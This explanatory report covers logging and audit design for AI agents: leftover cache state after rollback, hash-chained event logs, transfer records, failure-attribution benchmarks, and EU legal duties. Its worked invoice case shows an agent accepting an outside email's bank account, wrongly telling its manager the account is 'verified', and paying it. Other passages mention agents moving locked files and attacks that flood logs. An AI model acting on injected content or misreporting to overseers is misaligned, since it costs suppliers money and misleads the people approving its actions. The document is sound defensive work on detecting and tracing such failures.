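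Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, showed that such leftovers can change what an agent does. Their agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient. A document, tool result or user message had named a different recipient in an earlier attempt, which the application had then rejected and deleted. Zhang and Yang gave the model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the corrected transcript. The file went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one.

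The 63 cases covered seven open models. Two models failed in all nine of their cases, and three never failed. Even when the deleted text only mentioned the other recipient neutrally, without giving an order, failures occurred in 7 of 21 cases. All 25 failures disappeared when the researchers replaced the recipient's name in the deleted text with neutral words of the same length, so the content caused the failures, not a difference in length. The problem also appeared with the built-in rollback of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, even though the visible history was correct afterwards.

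The failure occurs only when a session keeps its cache after the rollback. It does not affect caches that the server reuses only when the new request contains the same text. An operator who runs the model can rebuild the cache or restore a copy from before the rejected attempt. Customers of commercial services often can't check the cache, because those services hide its state. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness note in its records when the cache can't be checked.

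Some providers also return state that the customer can keep but not read, such as OpenAI's encrypted reasoning and compaction items. If the agent has read the email about 8846, either item might carry that number forward while B3 still lists 3310. An operator can check for this by running the same decision in a new session that contains only the instructions and the store. If the two sessions regularly lead to different payments, the store is missing something that affects the decision. For important tasks, the harness can avoid the compaction item by having a model write a plain-text summary instead.

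### Making the record count by design

A developer can make an agent depend more on its store by removing its other sources of information. A bottleneck such as ABBEL's removes the visible history. To remove the other sources, the harness has to start each call with a clean cache and no unreadable items. These measures don't ensure that the model uses the belief well. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents moved files that were listed as locked directly above the command, and habits from training, like those of Devstral-small, remain in the weights whatever the prompt contains.

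A gate works even if the model ignores the record. Code that checked each command against Mouseli and Moayedi's correct table would have refused all 52 violations in the table condition. For the invoice agent, the harness can go further and leave the account number out of the payment tool. The model would ask to pay invoice 1041, and the code would take the account from entry B3, so an accountant who reads that entry would know which account the next payment will use.

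This guarantee covers only the fields the code reads. A gate can ensure that a payment above $5,000 has the manager's approval, but not that the agent described the invoice to her accurately or asked her at the right time. Conclusions in free text, such as whether an email looks genuine, are also hard for code to enforce. To check whether the agent acts on those entries, the operator has to alter them and watch what it does.

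## What must be logged so that a decision can be reconstructed?

Suppose the invoice agent paid Northgate's $7,200 into the account ending in 8846 on 13 March. In April, Northgate writes that it hasn't been paid. The finance manager corrects entry B3 and asks an accountant to find out what went wrong. The store now lists the correct account, ending in 3310, but the payment depended on what the store contained on 13 March.

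According to Ding and colleagues, an agent with lasting state should be able to record what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted. An accountant could use an archive of old values to find when B3 changed, but she would still need the evidence for the change, the prompt the model received before the payment, the manager's approval and the exact payment call. The harness has to record all of these at the time.

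### Rebuilding the store as it was

An append-only log keeps every event in order, and the harness can add to it but never edit it. If every change to the store goes through the log, ordinary code can rebuild the store from the log alone:

$$S_k = f(S_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is event number $k$, $S_k$ is the store after that event, and $f$ is a fixed program that applies one event. To see the store just before event 15, the accountant starts with an empty store and applies events 1 to 14. Anyone who does this with the same log gets the same store. Software developers call this method event sourcing.

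*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an open-source harness built this way. Each event records its identifier, type, content and time, the person or component that produced it, and a pointer to the event that caused it. In a demonstration, the agent researches three sample companies and produces 671 events, including 103 model calls. A reader can trace a claim about one company's revenue back to the model call that produced it and the document it was based on.

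A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so replay can't call it again. Instead, the harness stores each answer under a hash of the full request, a short code that changes with almost any change to the text, and looks up the answer during replay. In a strict mode, the harness also reruns its own code and stops at the first event that differs from the log. This exposes anything the agent relied on but the harness failed to record, such as a clock reading. Replay shows what the model received and answered, but not whether it would give the same answer again.

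The same log lets a tester alter an entry and rerun a decision without repeating the earlier model calls. In a 200-step run, for example, the tester can copy the steps before step 150, change one setting and continue live from there. Nakajima does not claim that the design improves an agent's work, and the demonstration uses prerecorded answers, so it tests little beyond the replay mechanism.

Other harnesses use similar logs. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a toolkit for building agents, saves each event in less than a millisecond and resumes an interrupted conversation by replaying the saved events. It also logs every compaction and the events it removed from the prompt, so an auditor can find out when a rule left the context. *L3M* (2026) computes the prompt from the log, so an auditor can regenerate it for any step. For long histories, *ChronoMem* (2026) adds snapshots of the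 whole memory, so restoring an old version doesn't require a replay from the beginning.

An event's time is when the agent learned a fact, which may be later than when the fact became true. If Northgate had really changed its bank on 1 March and the register had listed the change on 9 March, a payment to the old account on 5 March would have been wrong but reasonable. An auditor needs both dates to distinguish such a mistake from carelessness.

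### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

Someone who wanted to hide the reason for the wrong payment could edit the log before the accountant reads it. Hash chaining makes such an edit detectable. The hash of each entry covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

A toy version, simple enough to calculate by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Somebody might later change 8846 in entry 2 to 3310 to make it look as if the email had confirmed the old account.

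| Entry | Original content | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Register lists account 3310 | 7 × 0 + 3310 = 3310 | 310 | 310 |
| 2 | Email gives account 8846 | 7 × 310 + 8846 = 11016 | 016 | 480 |
| 3 | Agent pays $7200 | 7 × 16 + 7200 = 7312 | 312 | 560 |

The altered entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash of 016. If the forger replaces that hash with 480, entry 3 no longer matches its own stored hash. If the forger recalculates every hash, the chain is consistent again but ends in 560 instead of 312. An accountant who wrote down 312 on the day of the payment would notice the difference.

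In the toy version, a forger could add 1,000 to a number without changing the hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. But somebody still has to keep a recent hash where the forger can't reach it. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines the hashes of a batch of events into one 32-byte code and publishes it on a blockchain. With batches of 100, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. A supplier in a dispute could then check one disclosed entry with a few additional hashes, without seeing the rest of the log or trusting the company's own servers. A small firm could get much the same protection by emailing the latest hash to its accountant every evening.

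A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since that hash, but not that they were true or that the harness recorded everything. If the harness never logged the email, the chain would still be valid, but the accountant wouldn't know where 8846 came from.

### Eight places where content crosses

Shah and Kathrotia propose a way to decide what to record. Their harness moves content among four places: the model's context, the full history of the session, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the environment in which the agent acts. They argue that many failures happen in these transfers, where ordinary logs record little. Content may enter without a check, lose something in a rewrite, or stay behind when a rollback should have removed it. They specify a record for each of eight transfers:

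| Transfer | Main things to record | What code can check | What needs a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool result enters the context | Source, trust and confidentiality labels, the tool call that produced it | Whether the labels stay attached | Nothing |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | A hash of each, and why each memory was let in | Whether the files have changed and the memories are allowed | Nothing |
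| Compaction: a summary replaces old text | Identifiers and constraints kept or dropped, and a link to the full text | Whether identifiers such as "1041" survive | Whether each constraint survives in meaning |
| Memory write: the agent saves something for later | Source, writer and authority | Whether the provenance is acceptable | Which authority label fits |
| Consolidation: the harness merges memories | The entries merged and the entries replaced | Whether sources and withdrawals carry over | Which authority label fits |
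| Action: the agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval and time | Permissions and policy | A forecast of the outcome, if wanted |
| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | Matching versions of files, transcript, memory and model cache, and effects already carried out | Whether the versions match | Nothing |
| Delegation: the agent gives work to another agent | The task, labels and permissions passed on, and the result | Whether the helper has only permissions its sender had | Nothing |

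All eight records share one format, with the previous record's hash, the time, the responsible person, the inputs and outputs, and the result of each check. Harness code writes the records because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong.

The record of an approval also includes a count of the agent's uses of it. Suppose the manager approves the payment for invoice 1041, and the harness crashes just after sending the money. If it restarts from an earlier point, it may find her approval and pay again. A count kept outside the conversation would prevent this, but a rollback could erase one kept in the transcript. Existing logs often lack such information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs through a rule checker and found that they rarely included approvals and never included times.

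A check needs a model when it depends on what a text means. Code can search a summary for "1041", but a summary can mention a rule and still omit its details, as "check with the manager about large payments" omits the $5,000 limit. In the proposed design, a model lists the user's constraints before the agent reads anything from outside, and later judges whether each one is still in the summary. Code then blocks or repairs a summary that lacks one. The harness logs the checking model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can review that judgment too. No check in the table establishes that a saved claim is true. Programmers can test code before the agent saves it as working, but office tasks seldom have a comparable test.

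Recording transfers takes little time or storage. In 20,000 trial calls, most transfers took 12 to 22 microseconds to log, and a record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte. Model checks and the storage of full texts and screenshots require far more computing resources.

### A test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested their logging code on 240 multi-step runs, half of them normal and half containing one of six kinds of planted fault, including a constraint missing from a summary, a memory with too much authority, an approval reused after a rollback and leftover cached state. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with a trace in the style of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

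| Log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code and a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Using the OpenTelemetry trace led to many false alarms on normal runs because it had no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. The code-only checks missed faults only when a summary dropped a constraint but kept every identifier. The links between inputs and outputs mattered most, and without them the full system located the faulty step in 48.3% of the faulty runs.

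These figures show that the records can reveal the faults they were built to reveal. They don't reliably indicate how often the method would explain a real failure, because the same researchers chose the faults and the fields. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design needs broader tests with live models. It also doesn't address some attacks, such as flooding the log or steering the agent to a channel that the harness doesn't log. They assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that its operator won't rewrite the log.

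### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have tested automatic diagnosis from ordinary logs on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The task is to find the earliest step where correcting a mistake would have made the run succeed. In the original 2025 result, cited by Shah and Kathrotia, the best of three methods found that step in 14.2% of cases.

Newer methods do much better. The table combines results from two papers. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asks recent models to name the step.

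| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best early method | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| Error tracing with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The early methods did no better than guessing on short runs. The 2026 models match the elaborate method without its added components, but those figures are rough because Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested only 28 long runs, judging by the percentages they report.

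In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used which earlier results, then traces the failure through that map. Across three models, this method found the exact step where the mistake occurred in 48.9% to 52.7% of all 184 runs, compared with 14.7% to 17.9% when the same models read the whole log at once. The advantage mostly disappears if it is enough to land within three steps of the mistake. Both methods did so in roughly 60% to 70% of runs, and reading the whole log worked slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A reviewer willing to read a few entries on either side of the suggested one may therefore gain little from the map.

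Deng and colleagues also scored up to 80.3% on a second benchmark, where researchers had deliberately inserted the errors, but simple reading located about 70% of those errors. Inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones, which is another reason for caution about the 98.3% in Shah and Kathrotia's test.

Better records would help with only some of these failures. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, and another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it and counted five shared films instead of six. A record of inputs would show which table the second agent had used, but somebody would still have to read the table to notice the overlooked film.

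The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this made reliable diagnosis impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs and system descriptions. An automatic investigator found the responsible step in 17% of these cases when given only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when given everything. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised the result to 33%. In these tests the investigator knew the correct answer to the task, as an accountant usually would when investigating a supplier's complaint.

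### Whether people find the errors

No study seems to have measured how well people find errors in an agent's belief or plan records. The closest evidence comes from the experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues. When they worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They then settled the uncertain cases together. Even specialists with complete records therefore disagree fairly often about where a failure began, so the answers used to score the automatic methods depend partly on judgment.

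What the log keeps also affects how much reviewers agree. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of faulty security repairs in which judges agreed more about the type of mistake than about the exact turn where it began. The judges agreed least when the log kept only the final version of the file. To test whether reviewers would catch bad entries, an operator could plant some in a copy of the store, such as a changed account number or an unsupported conclusion, and count how many the reviewers find.

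### Why missing provenance can't be added afterwards

The harness must log the source of each entry along with its content, because an operator can't work out the source from the content alone if a dispute arises later. An account number, for example, reads the same whatever its source. A model asked to explain the entry could offer a plausible origin, but it would be guessing. Ding and colleagues also conclude that a system that drops source fields can't recover them, however faithfully it preserves the content.

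Ding and colleagues find that auditing and rollback tend to fail together, because if a payment has no link to the entries behind it, nobody can list the other payments that relied on the same bad entry. Only a fifth of the 435 works in their survey deal with auditing, and far fewer deal with rollback. None reports how well an agent recovered after its state was corrupted, or what resources the recovery took. The share of works that address forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026. The survey deliberately searched for such work, so its figures are more likely to overstate than understate how much of the field addresses these topics.

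### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how it works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system.

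These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles would not normally cover the invoice agent. They would cover an agent that ranked job applicants, but it is unclear whether its beliefs and plans would have to be logged. Article 12 refers to "events" and doesn't mention beliefs, plans or reasoning, but for remote biometric identification it lists specific items, including the period of each use and the database searched. A change to a belief that leads to an applicant's rejection is arguably an event relevant to risk, but a provider could also argue that a log of inputs, tool calls and results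 is enough. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, a log of tool calls alone revealed only a sixth of the planted faults, so a provider that logged only inputs, tool calls and results might comply and still be unable to explain a decision.

Six months is also short for an audit. If the company deleted its March logs in September, an accountant reviewing the year's payments in December could not reconstruct the Northgate payment. Tax and accounting rules often require a company to keep its invoices for years, but they were not written with an agent's intermediate beliefs in mind.

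### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

The email about the new account contains somebody's name and address. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, among others. Erasure is difficult in an append-only log because the log is designed to prevent deletion. Ding and colleagues note that a permanent record of where data came from helps with accountability but hinders deletion, and that the works they reviewed have not reconciled the two.

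A partial solution is to keep personal text out of the chain. Shah and Kathrotia put hashes and labels in the log and the full text in a separate store, which the operator can encrypt or restrict. The operator can then delete the text, or destroy the key that decrypts it, without breaking the chain. Short identifiers need a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone could hash all 10,000 four-digit account endings and see which one matched.

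Deleting a decision's inputs still makes it impossible to replay the decision in full. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep a conversation for as long as any memory derived from it survives, which could mean years. A company could instead delete both together, using the links in the log to find the summaries and memories that contain the same person's data. Even a keyed hash may remain personal data while the company holds the key, so the design reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

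### Auditing the Northgate payment

The accountant now has a log of the kind described above. In this version of the case, the harness let the model change B3 by itself, and the payment tool took the account number from that entry.

| Event | What happened | Recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | An email gives 8846 as Northgate's new account | Outside sender |
| 11 | A second email, apparently from Northgate's contact, confirms 8846 | Outside sender |
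| 12 | The model marks step P1.2 as done and changes B3 from 3310 to 8846 | Events 9 and 11 |
| 13 | The agent asks the manager to approve $7,200 to "Northgate's verified account" | B1, and B3 as of event 12 |
| 14 | The manager approves | Event 13 |
| 15 | The agent pays $7,200 to 8846 | B3 as of event 12, and event 14 |
| 16 | Northgate reports that it has not received the money | Phone call to the manager |
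| 17 | The manager corrects B3 to 3310 | Event 16 |

She works through it in six steps:

1. She recalculates the hashes up to the end of March and compares the last one with the copy in her own files. They match, so nobody has altered events 9 to 15 since then.
2. She replays the first 14 events. B3 contained 8846 just before the payment, so the agent acted on its store, and the mistake was already there.
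3. She follows the inputs back from event 15 to event 12 and then to the two emails. Both came from outside, and neither answered a message that the agent had sent to the contact in the supplier register. The completion test for P1.2 required confirmation through that contact.
4. She reads the request the manager received. It called the account verified and didn't mention that the number had changed, so the approval was genuine but rested on a false statement.
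5. She searches forward for anything else that used event 12. No other payment did.
6. She copies the log up to event 11, labels both emails as unconfirmed and runs the next decision 20 times with a simulated payment tool. If the agent usually contacts Northgate first, a source label would probably have prevented the loss.

Which step was responsible depends on the definition. Under the Who&When rule, it is event 12, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to a correct payment. Chen and colleagues would assign the failure to a later checker whose job was to catch the mistake, who might be the manager at event 14. Her approval was supposed to cover the account as well as the amount, but the agent had given her no reason to doubt the account. The log doesn't contain enough information to determine whether checking the number was her job. Shah and Kathrotia likewise separate finding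 a technical cause from assigning legal or organisational responsibility.

The accountant also can't be certain why the model accepted the second email, because any reasoning it wrote may be incomplete. She can still recommend that the harness enforce the earlier rule that only the supplier register can change B3, and that every approval request include the account number and the date it last changed.
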